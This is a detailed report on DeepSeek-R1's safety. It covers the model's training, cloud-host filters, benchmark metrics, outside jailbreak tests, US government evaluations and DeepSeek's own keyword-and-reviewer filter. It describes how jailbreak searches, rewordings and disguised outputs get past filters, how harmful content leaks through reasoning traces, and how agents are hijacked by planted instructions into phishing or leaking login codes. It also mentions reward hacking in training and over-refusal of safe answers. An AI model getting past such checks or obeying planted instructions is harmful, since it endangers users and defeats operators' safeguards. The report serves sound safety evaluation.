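# DeepSeek-R1 on cloud platforms: content filters, safety reviews and Microsoft's retrained version

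## DeepSeek-R1 and what a cloud host can add to it

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that continues a text one short piece, or token, at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it as a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before giving an answer. DeepSeek (2025) announced it on 20 January and claimed that it performed on a par with o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time. OpenAI had not published o1's inner workings, but DeepSeek let anyone download R1 under the MIT licence, which allows people to copy, change and sell the work with almost no conditions.

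The download consists of R1's 671 billion weights, the numbers set during training. The model has a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network, so each token uses about 37 billion weights. A machine still has to hold all 671 billion, and few companies own hardware that large. Many companies instead rent the model from a cloud host such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock.

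Someone who downloads R1's weights has the whole model and can run it bare, with no filter on its input or output. Someone who rents R1 from a cloud host uses the same weights inside a wrapper, meaning all the surrounding software meant to stop harmful use. When R1 on a cloud platform refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from either the weights or the wrapper, and the user usually cannot tell which. This matters because people who download the weights do not get the host's wrapper.

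### How DeepSeek trained R1, and where harm came into it

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a series of training stages, nearly all of them about reasoning. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model trained on web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. They first fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable, step-by-step thinking.

A first stage of reinforcement learning followed. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and simple rules scored them, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer matched the known one or whether code passed its tests. The training adjusted the model's weights to make attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. A further reward kept the model from mixing languages. This stage did not score responses for harmfulness.

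DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, and the other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. Guo and colleagues list no safety category, but they reused part of the data behind an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, and that data may have included some examples of refusal.

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmlessness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second and final stage of reinforcement learning, when it also applied a reward for helpfulness. The harmlessness score came from a separate model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Harmlessness training used 12,000 questions, about one in thirteen of all the reinforcement-learning questions the paper counts. DeepSeek limited the number of steps because, with more training on rewards from a learned model, R1 tended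 to find ways of scoring well without getting better. The paper documents a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on programming contests fell.

So R1 did get some safety training, but only a little, at the end of its training. Tests are needed to show how much it achieved, since a few hundred steps can change a model's refusals a good deal. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its built-in protections, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this.

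### Two texts in every response

R1 writes its working, called the reasoning trace, between a pair of markers called think tags, and puts its answer after them. Some products show the trace to the user, some collapse it and some remove it. Traces averaged 8,793 tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with fewer than 100 for a question like one plus one.

Both the reasoning trace and the final answer can contain harmful information. A model may explain in its trace how a dangerous thing works, then decide not to help and end with a polite refusal. Anyone who can read the trace still gets the information. Guo and colleagues measured the difference this makes on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The bare model's safety score was 58.0% with the trace hidden and 35.0% with it included. DeepSeek had tried to address this problem in training by applying the harmlessness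 reward to the trace and answer together (the helpfulness reward covered only the answer), but on these figures the reward did not solve it.

Any safety figure for R1 therefore needs a note of which text the testers judged. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who retrained R1 at Microsoft, scored the "thinking" and the "answer" separately. The distinction also matters for filters, because a filter that checks only the answer misses anything unsafe in the longer "thinking".

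### Where protection can go in

A host or developer can act at five points.

| Point | What happens there | Changes the weights? | Survives a download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | The host tests the model and decides whether to offer it | No | No |
| Input filter | Software reads the request and can stop it before it reaches the model | No | No |
| Output filter | Software reads what the model wrote and can withhold it | No | No |
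| Monitoring | The host or its customer watches use over time and can step in | No | No |
| Post-training | A developer trains the finished model further on chosen examples or rewards | Yes | Yes, in copies of the retrained version |

The review is the easiest of these to overrate. It can find faults and lead a host to reject a model or put a stronger filter on it, but the review itself does not change the model's weights.

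Post-training is the only entry in the table that stays with the model files wherever they are run. It protects only the people who use the retrained version, and the original remains available. It also doesn't replace the wrapper. According to the model card for *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft's retrained R1, the model may still produce harmful content, and developers should add content filtering and continuous monitoring themselves.

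*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction between "system-level" defences, which leave the model alone, and "model-level" defences, which alter it. It counts a system prompt, the standing instructions that a service puts before every conversation, as model-level. This report groups system prompts with the wrapper, because they change no weights and whoever downloads the model can leave them out. The paper also gives a reason for using both kinds of defence. Once a user has got past a model's refusals, the model can help disguise its own output so that an output filter fails to recognise it.

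Microsoft applies a content filter to R1 by default and lets customers opt out. Amazon offers a filter, its guardrail service, but leaves customers to configure it and attach it to the model. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* "strongly" recommends using it.

### How testers put a number on it

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it, for one harmful behaviour, as

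$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *f* is the model under test and *y* is the harmful behaviour the tester wants to draw out. The attack method *g* produces *N* prompts, each written *x*ᵢ. The simplest *g* sends the harmful requests unchanged. The model's output for each prompt, cut off after *T* tokens, is *f*ₜ(*x*ᵢ). The classifier *c*, normally another language model, returns 1 if that output contains the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The rate is the share of ones, and the headline figure is the average rate over many behaviours. One outside team reported a rate of 100% for R1, which means the classifier returned 1 every time.

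Two of these symbols stand for choices that can change the result. One is the cut-off *T*, which Mazeika and colleagues found could alone change the rates in earlier work by up to 30%. They fixed it at 512 tokens, which was sensible for the models of early 2024, but R1's trace may be longer than that, in which case the answer would never reach the classifier. The other choice is the classifier itself. When DeepSeek's team ran HarmBench, they judged a smaller model (Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters) too unreliable and replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two teams' HarmBench results for R1 can therefore measure rather different things.

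Attack success rate is also limited because it counts only unsafe responses, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. Guo and colleagues therefore sorted responses to their own test questions into three groups. An unsafe response fails the safety standard. A safe response engages with the question, acknowledges the risk and gives suitable cautions. A rejection is a bare refusal, whether from the model or from a filter. DeepSeek considers a rejection better than an unsafe response but worse than a safe one.

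Two competitors in that test show why it helps to report unsafe responses and rejections separately. DeepSeek's team found 10.7% of responses unsafe for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.0% for o1, but Claude rejected only 3.6% of the questions while o1 rejected 50.4%. Claude therefore gave safe, substantive answers to about 86% of the questions, compared with about 41% for o1. A filter can also produce a similar unsafe rate with far fewer safe, substantive answers, so a drop in the unsafe rate means little without knowing what replaced the unsafe responses.

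HarmBench supplies the requests for much of the testing of R1. The full set holds 510 harmful behaviours, of which 110 come with images and do not concern a text model like R1. The other 400 fall into three kinds:

- **Standard** (200): a harmful request that stands on its own, in a sentence or so.
- **Contextual** (100): a request together with background material that it refers to. Mazeika and colleagues wanted cases where a search engine would be almost no use, so that the model's help would make a real difference.
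- **Copyright** (100): a request to reproduce protected text, such as the lyrics of a song. A program checks the output against the original text, so no judge has to form an opinion.

The contextual requests may be the most informative of the three. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that jailbreaks, prompts built to get past a model's refusals, are considerably more successful when they set a harmful purpose in a realistic story or personal situation.

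Copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics, make up a quarter of HarmBench's text set, so a model that complied with all of them and refused everything else would still have an attack success rate of 25%. Guo and colleagues found that R1 did poorly on these requests. A high overall HarmBench figure for R1 therefore combines song lyrics with weapons and cybercrime, and only a breakdown by category can separate them.

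### Timeline

All dates are in 2025.

- **20 January:** DeepSeek releases R1 and its weights.
- **29 January:** Microsoft adds R1 to Azure AI Foundry, a catalogue of more than 1,800 models, and to GitHub.
- **30 January:** Amazon offers R1 through Bedrock Marketplace, where, according to Amazon, customers run models on infrastructure that they manage themselves.
- **10 March:** Amazon adds a "serverless" R1 to Bedrock. Amazon now runs the machines, and the customer only sends requests.
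- **17 April:** GitHub (2025) announces MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's retrained version, in its model catalogue.
- **6 June:** Moneypenny (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, announces that Azure has added DeepSeek's own update of R1.

Microsoft listed the model nine days after its release, and Amazon did so after ten. DeepSeek published its fullest safety measurements later. They include some comparison scores from April 2025, so neither host can have had them in their present form when it decided to offer R1.

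## How the unprotected model did in outside tests

The best-known outside test of R1 appeared on 31 January 2025, two days after Microsoft listed the model and one day after Amazon did. Cisco, the American network equipment maker, ran the test with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and reported an attack success rate of 100%. That figure is easy to misread without knowing the team's method.

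### Fifty requests and an automated search

Six researchers did the work, some at the university and some at Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and used a program that kept rewriting each one until the model answered it or the program ran out of tries. Software flagged refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. R1 gave an affirmative answer to all 50 requests. Cisco says the assessment cost less than $50.

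The team set every model's temperature, which controls how much chance goes into the choice of each token, to 0. At that setting a model always takes the most likely token, which makes the result easier for others to repeat. Removing this randomness doesn't make a model more cautious, so ITPro overstated the effect when it described the setting as making the models keep to their guardrails as strictly as possible.

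Cisco tested five other models and charted the rates, but news reports of the chart disagree about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* gives 26%, the same as for o1-preview, the early version of o1. Capacity, which reproduced the chart, gives 36%. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts every model other than R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%, which fits Capacity's figure and rules out 26%.

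There is a smaller discrepancy over GPT-4o. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives 86% for a "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist, but a reader commenting under Cisco's post links that figure to ChatGPT. The 64% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is the least certain rate because it comes only from HackSignal.

| Model | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 | 95% interval |
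|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 50 | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% | 48 | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% | 43 | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 64% | 32 | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% | 18 | 23–51% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% | 13 | 15–40% |

The last column allows for the small sample. Suppose the search would succeed on a share *p* of all requests of this kind. The chance of 50 successes out of 50 is then *p* multiplied by itself 50 times. A two-sided 95% interval stops at the value of *p* for which that chance has fallen to 2.5%:

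$$p^{50}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.025^{1/50}\approx 0.929$$

Failing all 50 requests therefore supports a failure rate of at least about 93%, but does not show that R1 would fail on every request in HarmBench. Intervals calculated the same way for the other models show that R1 did clearly worse than Claude and o1-preview. It failed on two more requests than Llama, a difference well within chance. One reader made this point under Cisco's post, writing that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better".

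Requests for song lyrics probably did not inflate the figure. HarmBench has seven categories of harm, including copyright, and Cisco's 50 requests covered six of them. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which the six people behind Cisco's post finished four days later, drew its 50 requests only from HarmBench's standard ones. If Cisco chose its requests the same way, its result excludes contextual requests as well as copyright ones.

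Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test could not show this, because it compared finished models that differ in many ways, and its results give some reason to doubt it. The only other reasoning model in the comparison, o1-preview, had the lowest rate of the six, and Llama, which is not a reasoning model, came within two requests of R1's total. DeepSeek's small amount of harmlessness training is at least as good an explanation.

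### What the 100% counts

Cisco's rate is the percentage of requests "for which jailbreaks were found". A request counts if one prompt works, however many failed before it, so the rate is very different from the chance that R1 answers a harmful question when someone types it once.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a model refuses nine attack prompts out of ten, and the search makes 50 independent attempts at each request. The chance that at least one attempt works is

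$$1-0.9^{50}\approx 0.995$$

and the model scores 99.5% on Cisco's measure, although it refused 90% of what it saw. (A real search learns from its failures, so it may need fewer attempts.) Wu, Li and Ni (2025), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, also used HarmBench but counted success prompt by prompt, so each failed attempt lowers their rate. Nobody should put their figures and Cisco's in one column.

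This kind of rate also depends on how extensively the attack searches for jailbreaks. Cisco's post gives 26% for o1-preview. In the paper that followed, Sabbaghi and colleagues report 56% for o1-preview and again 100% for DeepSeek. Their method also kept finding new jailbreaks as they gave it more iterations. The gap between the two models shrank from 74 percentage points to 44 within a week, most likely because the attack had improved, while DeepSeek's rate could not rise above 100%.

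An answer can also count as a success on this measure without being useful. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that an automated search sometimes rewrote a harmful request into a nearly harmless one, and the judge still gave the answer a high score for harm. The US government's testers saw a related effect in GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the best public jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in the model's answers about cyberattacks. Cisco's human check probably caught some empty successes, and Sabbaghi and colleagues checked all of their successes by hand, but neither team graded how much the answers would help someone do harm.

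### Which R1, and which rivals

Cisco does not say where its team sent the prompts. The team may have run the weights on its own machines, rented R1 from another host or used DeepSeek's official service, which has a filter that DeepSeek calls its risk control system. The 100% success rate describes the bare model if the team ran the weights itself, but R1 together with a filter that failed to stop the search if it used the official service. Dyos (2025), in the Fortune article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, described holes in "the company's chatbot", but Cisco's own post refers to the model.

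The choice of endpoint matters to anyone deciding whether to use R1 in the cloud. A reader commenting on Cisco's post asked why Nvidia and AWS would offer a model with such results, and whether he was missing something. He may have been missing the safeguards a cloud host puts around the model. Cisco doesn't report testing R1 with a cloud host's safeguards in place.

A similar doubt applies to the rival models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their weights private, so the researchers could reach GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude and Gemini only through a company's service. Any filter in that service may have stopped some of the prompts. Cisco credits o1's result to its "model guardrails" but does not rule out a filter. Llama, the only comparison model that anyone can run without a filter, scored 96%.

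Filters could explain part of the lead that o1-preview and Claude had over R1, but not all of it, because GPT-4o also ran on OpenAI's service and still scored 86%. Cisco did not report results with and without filters, so the size of their effect is unknown.

### A comparison in which the filter left a trace

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, did record a filter's effect. They compared R1 with a beta version of OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model, which they had early access to through OpenAI's safety-testing programme. Their software wrote 1,260 unsafe requests, three for every combination of 14 kinds of harm, six writing styles and five forms of persuasion. They gave each model each request once, without trying other wordings to get an unsafe answer. GPT-3.5 judged the responses, and the team reread those it had marked unsafe or unclear.

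R1 gave 151 unsafe responses (11.98%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.19%). Financial and property crime drew the most unsafe responses from R1, followed by violence, terrorism and hate speech. R1 did better on child abuse, self-harm and sexual content. Nobody reread the responses that GPT-3.5 had marked safe, so both totals may be too low.

The model called "R1" in this study was the 70-billion-parameter version, an existing Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so some of its refusals may come from Llama. The 671-billion-parameter R1 was too large for the team's hardware. The team also kept a default limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which a long reasoning trace can use up.

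Arrieta and colleagues ran R1 on their own server without added safeguards. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the 1,260 requests to o3-mini (44.8%) as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. The team counted each rejection as safe and acknowledges that it was assessing OpenAI's whole system, not o3-mini alone.

Their numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the filter mattered. Of the 695 requests that the filter let through, o3-mini answered 15 unsafely, or 2.2%. To match R1's total of 151 without the filter, o3-mini would have had to answer 136 of the 565 blocked requests unsafely. That is 24% of them, eleven times its rate on the rest. Even without the filter, a gap between the two models would probably remain. The filter presumably blocks the worst requests, so o3-mini's rate on those could be much higher, but models also refuse blatant requests most readily.

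The same team had earlier sent the same 1,260 requests to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, before OpenAI's service rejected requests this way. The automatic judge marked 59 of GPT-4's responses and 79 of GPT-4o's as unsafe, against 161 of R1's before the human check. Without that filter, the gap is two- to threefold rather than tenfold. The older GPT-3.5 seemed to do worse than R1. The comparison is rough because these are different models from o3-mini. But it also suggests that a good part of the tenfold gap came from OpenAI's filter, and that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 was still less safe than most of OpenAI's models.

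### Milder results, and sellers of guardrails

Murphy and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested the full R1 on about a dozen known jailbreaks in February 2025, alongside GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 70-billion-parameter version of R1. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that records refusals and grades how specific and convincing harmful answers are. They concluded that R1 seemed "somewhat less robust to jailbreaks than other models" and that the differences varied a lot by jailbreak. R1 stood out most on non-violent crime, such as fraud and cybercrime.

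Without a jailbreak, the 70-billion-parameter version and the three closed models refused nearly every request. After Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned all four on harmful examples, each scored above 80% for harmfulness and rarely refused. This supports the warning in DeepSeek's own paper about fine-tuning a public model, though the closed models that customers can fine-tune did no better.

The most alarming comparisons came from the *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) by Enkrypt AI, a company that sells guardrails. The report found that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output, four times more likely than o1 to produce insecure code, and four times more toxic than GPT-4o. These ratios are hard for a company choosing a filter to use without the underlying rates, because a factor of 11 could mean 11% against 1% or 88% against 8%.

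Enkrypt AI also found that 83% of its attempts to draw biased statements from R1 succeeded. GPT-4o and o1 showed similar bias, and only Claude 3 Opus did much better, with about a third as much. The company ran all these tests with its own product, Sentry Red Teaming.

Cisco sells such protection too. Its post mentions its AI Defense product and ends its summary by urging companies to use "third-party guardrails". Cisco and Enkrypt AI both gain if customers think an unprotected model is dangerous. That is no reason to dismiss their results, and Sabbaghi and colleagues have published their code, so others can check a method close to Cisco's. The companies' commercial interest shows more in what they chose to measure. Cisco counted an attack as successful if any attempt at a request worked, Enkrypt AI led with ratios, and neither reported how R1 did with a guardrail attached, which a buyer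 would need to know. FAR.AI's milder conclusion is a useful check on both.

### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 with American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

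This 94% may be more worrying than Cisco's 100%, because Cisco's program could try many prompts on each request, whereas CAISI describes a single technique that already circulates. An attacker can reuse a known technique without a search program or much skill. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek's models and 5–12% for the American ones. NIST's 94% falls just below the first range, so the two probably come from different parts of the evaluation.

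CAISI also measured agent hijacking. An agent is a model that acts for a user, for example by reading email and running programs. CAISI defines hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data the agent is likely to read, to make it do the attacker's task instead of the user's. The user has asked for nothing harmful and may be the victim, so a filter that checks only the user's request for harmful intent would not detect the attack.

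CAISI ran the agents in a simulated environment. Those built on R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than those built on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on login details. Ticong reports that agents built on the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that agents built on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

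According to Ticong, CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. That is possible for DeepSeek's models and for gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, but not for GPT-5 or Opus 4. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI said explicitly that for the safety and security tests it left the closed American models' filters on, as they are for the public, and ran the Chinese models with no added filters, as they would run on someone's own machine. It warned that tests through a hosted service might give different results.

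If CAISI used the same method in 2025, its figures of 94% for R1 and 8% for the American models mostly compare an unprotected model with models that have added safeguards. They fairly represent the difference between downloading R1 and paying for GPT-5. But they are a poor guide to R1 behind a cloud host's filter, and they don't isolate the effect of the weights. A separate rate for gpt-oss would help a lot, because it would allow a comparison of two unprotected models, but NIST's announcement gives a single figure for all the American models.

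CAISI doesn't sell guardrails, but outside interests were still involved in its evaluation. It was carrying out an order in President Trump's AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST announced the results with a statement from the Secretary of Commerce that "American AI dominates". The jailbreak gap is probably too large to be explained by presentation alone. The politics are a better reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from the gap than to doubt the gap itself. One such conclusion is the Secretary's view that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which applies equally to R1 on an American host and R1 on DeepSeek's own service.

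### Newer models

In a 2026 test of 15 closed models, Cisco measured attack success rates from about 2% to 65% for single prompts and from about 8% to 88% for attacks spread over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-prompt rate, 2.19%, but its multi-turn rate was 11.16%. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was about 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, so R1's weakness does not necessarily come from reasoning itself.

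DeepSeek's own models now refuse plain harmful requests much more reliably. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked 100% of direct harmful requests but that their attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area they tested. They used DeepSeek's official service for developers, so those rates include any filtering DeepSeek applies there.

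## DeepSeek's own filter, measured on and off

Most outside tests of R1 did not show how a filter would change the results. DeepSeek has measured this for its own filter, the risk control system on its official service. The company's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, was published in Nature in September 2025, and a safety report in its supplement gives results with the filter on and off. This is the most direct published measurement of a filter's effect on R1's results.

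### From keyword to withdrawal

The system acts only after R1 has responded. It then goes through four steps:

1. Software compares the user's query with a fixed list of keywords, which DeepSeek describes as common terms in "ethical and safety scenarios". If nothing matches, the response stands.
2. If something matches, the software puts the query and R1's response into a prewritten review prompt and sends it to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model without R1's reasoning training.
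3. V3 analyses in detail whether the response meets eleven numbered safety standards. It then lists which of them the response breaks, or returns −1 if it breaks none.
4. The system uses this verdict to decide whether to withdraw the response.

The first of the eleven standards instructs V3 to check for manipulation, such as role play and leading questions, and not to excuse unsafe content because it carries a disclaimer. Several others cover content most hosts would want to block, including advice on weapons, drugs, hacking and fraud, encouragement of self-harm, hateful content and private financial details. Some concern reliability. For instance, R1's answers should not include false medical advice or promises to phone someone or sign a contract. A few would be unusual on an American host. They require V3 to flag predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes, advice on getting round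 network restrictions, and anything that breaks "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations".

Each step can fail. The keyword list is applied only to the user's query, so a harmful response to an innocent-looking question never reaches V3. Users can also reword a request or disguise the words in it. DeepSeek evidently expects this. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes the company's user agreement, which forbids using "variants" to get around detection.

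V3 can also misclassify the text it reviews. The review prompt has one slot for a question and one for a response, so V3 apparently reviews a single exchange at a time, which would make harm that builds up over several turns harder to detect.

A user may be able to read part of a response before the filter withdraws it. Fortune (2025) reported that R1, on DeepSeek's website and app, began writing an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted it and apologised. The German broadcaster DW saw the chatbot delete an answer about Taiwan's status seconds after writing it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes such deletions to filters on the official app's servers, and adds that R1's training also shapes its political answers. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the system in its safety report made these deletions, but that system also withdraws responses after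 R1 has written them. DeepSeek's tests count a withdrawn response as a rejection, regardless of how much of it a user could have read first.

It is also unclear which users get this protection. The safety report refers only to DeepSeek's "official" services. DeepSeek's *create chat completion* page, for developers who connect their own software to its models, listed a content filter among the reasons a response might stop. That wording dates from June 2024, before R1, and does not identify the filter.

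### Plain questions

For the main test, DeepSeek's team wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labeled each response unsafe, safe or rejected. The safe shares below are 100% minus the unsafe and rejected shares.

| Test | Filter | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Off | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
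| Plain questions | On | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreak versions | Off | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreak versions | On | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

The catch rate is the share of unsafe responses that the filter removed. For the plain questions it comes to

$$\frac{25.2-8.5}{25.2}\approx 66\%$$

The filter reduced R1's unsafe responses from about 282 to 95, while rejections rose from about 63 to 306. It therefore withdrew about 243 responses, of which GPT-4o had classified 187 as unsafe and 56 as safe. The safe ones made up nearly a quarter of the withdrawn responses and 7% of all the safe answers R1 had given.

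These calculations assume that DeepSeek ran the filter over the same responses it had scored without it, though it doesn't say so in the safety report. If so, the filter can only move responses into the rejected group. If DeepSeek generated new responses for the second measurement, chance alone could shift the safe share by about four percentage points either way, and the share fell by only five. The detailed figures do fit the assumption, because DeepSeek also ran the test on V3, and the safe share fell in all four broad categories of harm for both models.

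A catch rate of 66% combines the keyword match with V3's review. Let *k* be the share of unsafe responses whose questions match a keyword, and *j* the share of those that V3 then condemns:

$$k \times j \approx 0.66$$

The keyword list must have matched the questions behind at least 66% of the unsafe responses, and V3 must have rejected at least 66% of the unsafe responses it read. Either step alone could account for the roughly one-third of unsafe responses that got through. DeepSeek does not report the two shares separately, so a host that wanted to improve the system would not know whether to extend the list or replace the reviewer.

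The catch rate also varies by subject:

| Category | Questions | Unsafe, off | Unsafe, on | Catch rate | Safe, off | Safe, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 320 | 19.7% | 9.1% | 54% | 76.5% | 73.7% |
| Illegal behaviour | 440 | 28.9% | 6.6% | 77% | 62.5% | 54.3% |
| Harmful behaviour | 200 | 32.5% | 13.0% | 60% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Ethical issues | 160 | 16.9% | 6.9% | 59% | 82.5% | 80.0% |

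The filter caught the most on illegal behaviour, perhaps because crimes involve distinctive words, while a biased remark may contain none of the words a blocklist would include. It also withdrew the most safe answers in that category, about 36 of the 56.

Without the filter, R1 gave a larger share of unsafe responses on illegal behaviour than any other model in the test. DeepSeek concludes from these figures that R1 "performs exceptionally well" in this category, which is true only with the filter on.

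With the filter on, R1's overall unsafe rate was slightly below those of o1 (9.0%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.7%). DeepSeek tested both of those models with their makers' own filters on, so the comparison is between complete services. The gap between R1 and o1 is about six questions out of 1,120, which is too small to rank them.

### The same questions inside jailbreaks

The team then collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and attached them at random to questions from the same set. GPT-4o again judged the responses, this time with instructions to look for manipulation. R1 without the filter gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of these prompts. The filter cut that to 4.3%, catching 95% of the unsafe responses.

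With the filter on, R1's unsafe rate was therefore lower for jailbreaks than for plain questions, where it was 8.5%. The safety report does not explain this. One likely reason is that a jailbreak template adds a lot of text to the query, which gives the keyword list more chances to match. V3 also has instructions to look out for this kind of manipulation.

The filter also removed a larger share of safe answers on jailbreak prompts than on plain questions, 31% compared with 7%. R1 answered 12.2% of the jailbreak prompts safely without the filter and 8.4% with it. This hardly matters for people trying to break the model, but it would matter for a novelist whose role-playing prompt looks like a jailbreak. DeepSeek gives no figures for harmless requests with the filter on and off, so the filter's over-refusal rate among ordinary users remains unknown.

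The results for V3 help to separate the filter from the model behind it:

| Jailbreak versions | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, filter off | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| R1, filter on | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| V3, filter off | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| V3, filter on | 2.3% | 46.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.2% | 21.9% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 29.7% | 25.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 57.3% | 12.3% |
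| o1 | 12.1% | 79.8% | 8.1% |

The catch rates for V3 were 94% on jailbreaks and 70% on plain questions, close to those for R1. The filter brought both models' unsafe rates below 5%, but V3 still gave safe answers to about half the jailbreak prompts, while R1 rejected nearly all of them. The filter can withdraw a bad answer but cannot write a better one. The two models share a base, V3-Base, and DeepSeek tested both without a filter, so the gap between 36.4% and 85.9% comes from their later training.

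*DeepSeek-R1* describes the unfiltered model's safety as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. The comparison holds for plain questions, where 25.2% of R1's responses and 22.0% of GPT-4o's were unsafe, but not for jailbreaks, where the rates were 85.9% and 30.4%. OpenAI's safeguards may account for part of the difference on jailbreaks.

DeepSeek also argues that open models do worse against jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no risk control system. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fits this argument poorly because its unsafe rate was slightly lower than GPT-4o's, even though DeepSeek names it as one of the open models at a disadvantage. The lack of a filter is a problem for R1 because so much of its unfiltered output in response to jailbreaks is unsafe.

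A 4.3% unsafe rate means something different for an attacker who keeps trying. DeepSeek attached its templates at random and does not describe any search for prompts that would get past the filter. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 16 attempts would be enough for an even chance of at least one unsafe response:

$$1-(1-0.043)^{16}\approx 0.50$$

The true number could be much higher if the successes cluster on a few questions, or lower if an attacker learns from failures. Cisco's test also allowed many attempts at each request, so its 100% is comparable to this kind of figure, not to the 4.3%.

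### HarmBench and the song lyrics

DeepSeek's safety score on HarmBench is the percentage of responses that its judge considered safe. The filter raised R1's score from 35.0% to 89.3% when the judge saw the reasoning trace, and from 58.0% to 96.3% when the trace was hidden. If every response not judged safe was unsafe, the filter caught 84% of unsafe responses in the first case and 91% in the second.

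DeepSeek counted the filter's refusals as safe on HarmBench, so the scores don't measure how many good answers the filter removed. This matters less here than it would elsewhere, because HarmBench's requests are meant to be harmful and a refusal is usually the right response.

With the filter on, the score was still seven points lower when the judge saw the trace, compared with 23 points lower without the filter. DeepSeek doesn't say whether V3 sees the trace during its review, but it may. If V3 saw only final answers, it would have had to withdraw many responses whose answers GPT-4o considered acceptable to narrow the gap this much.

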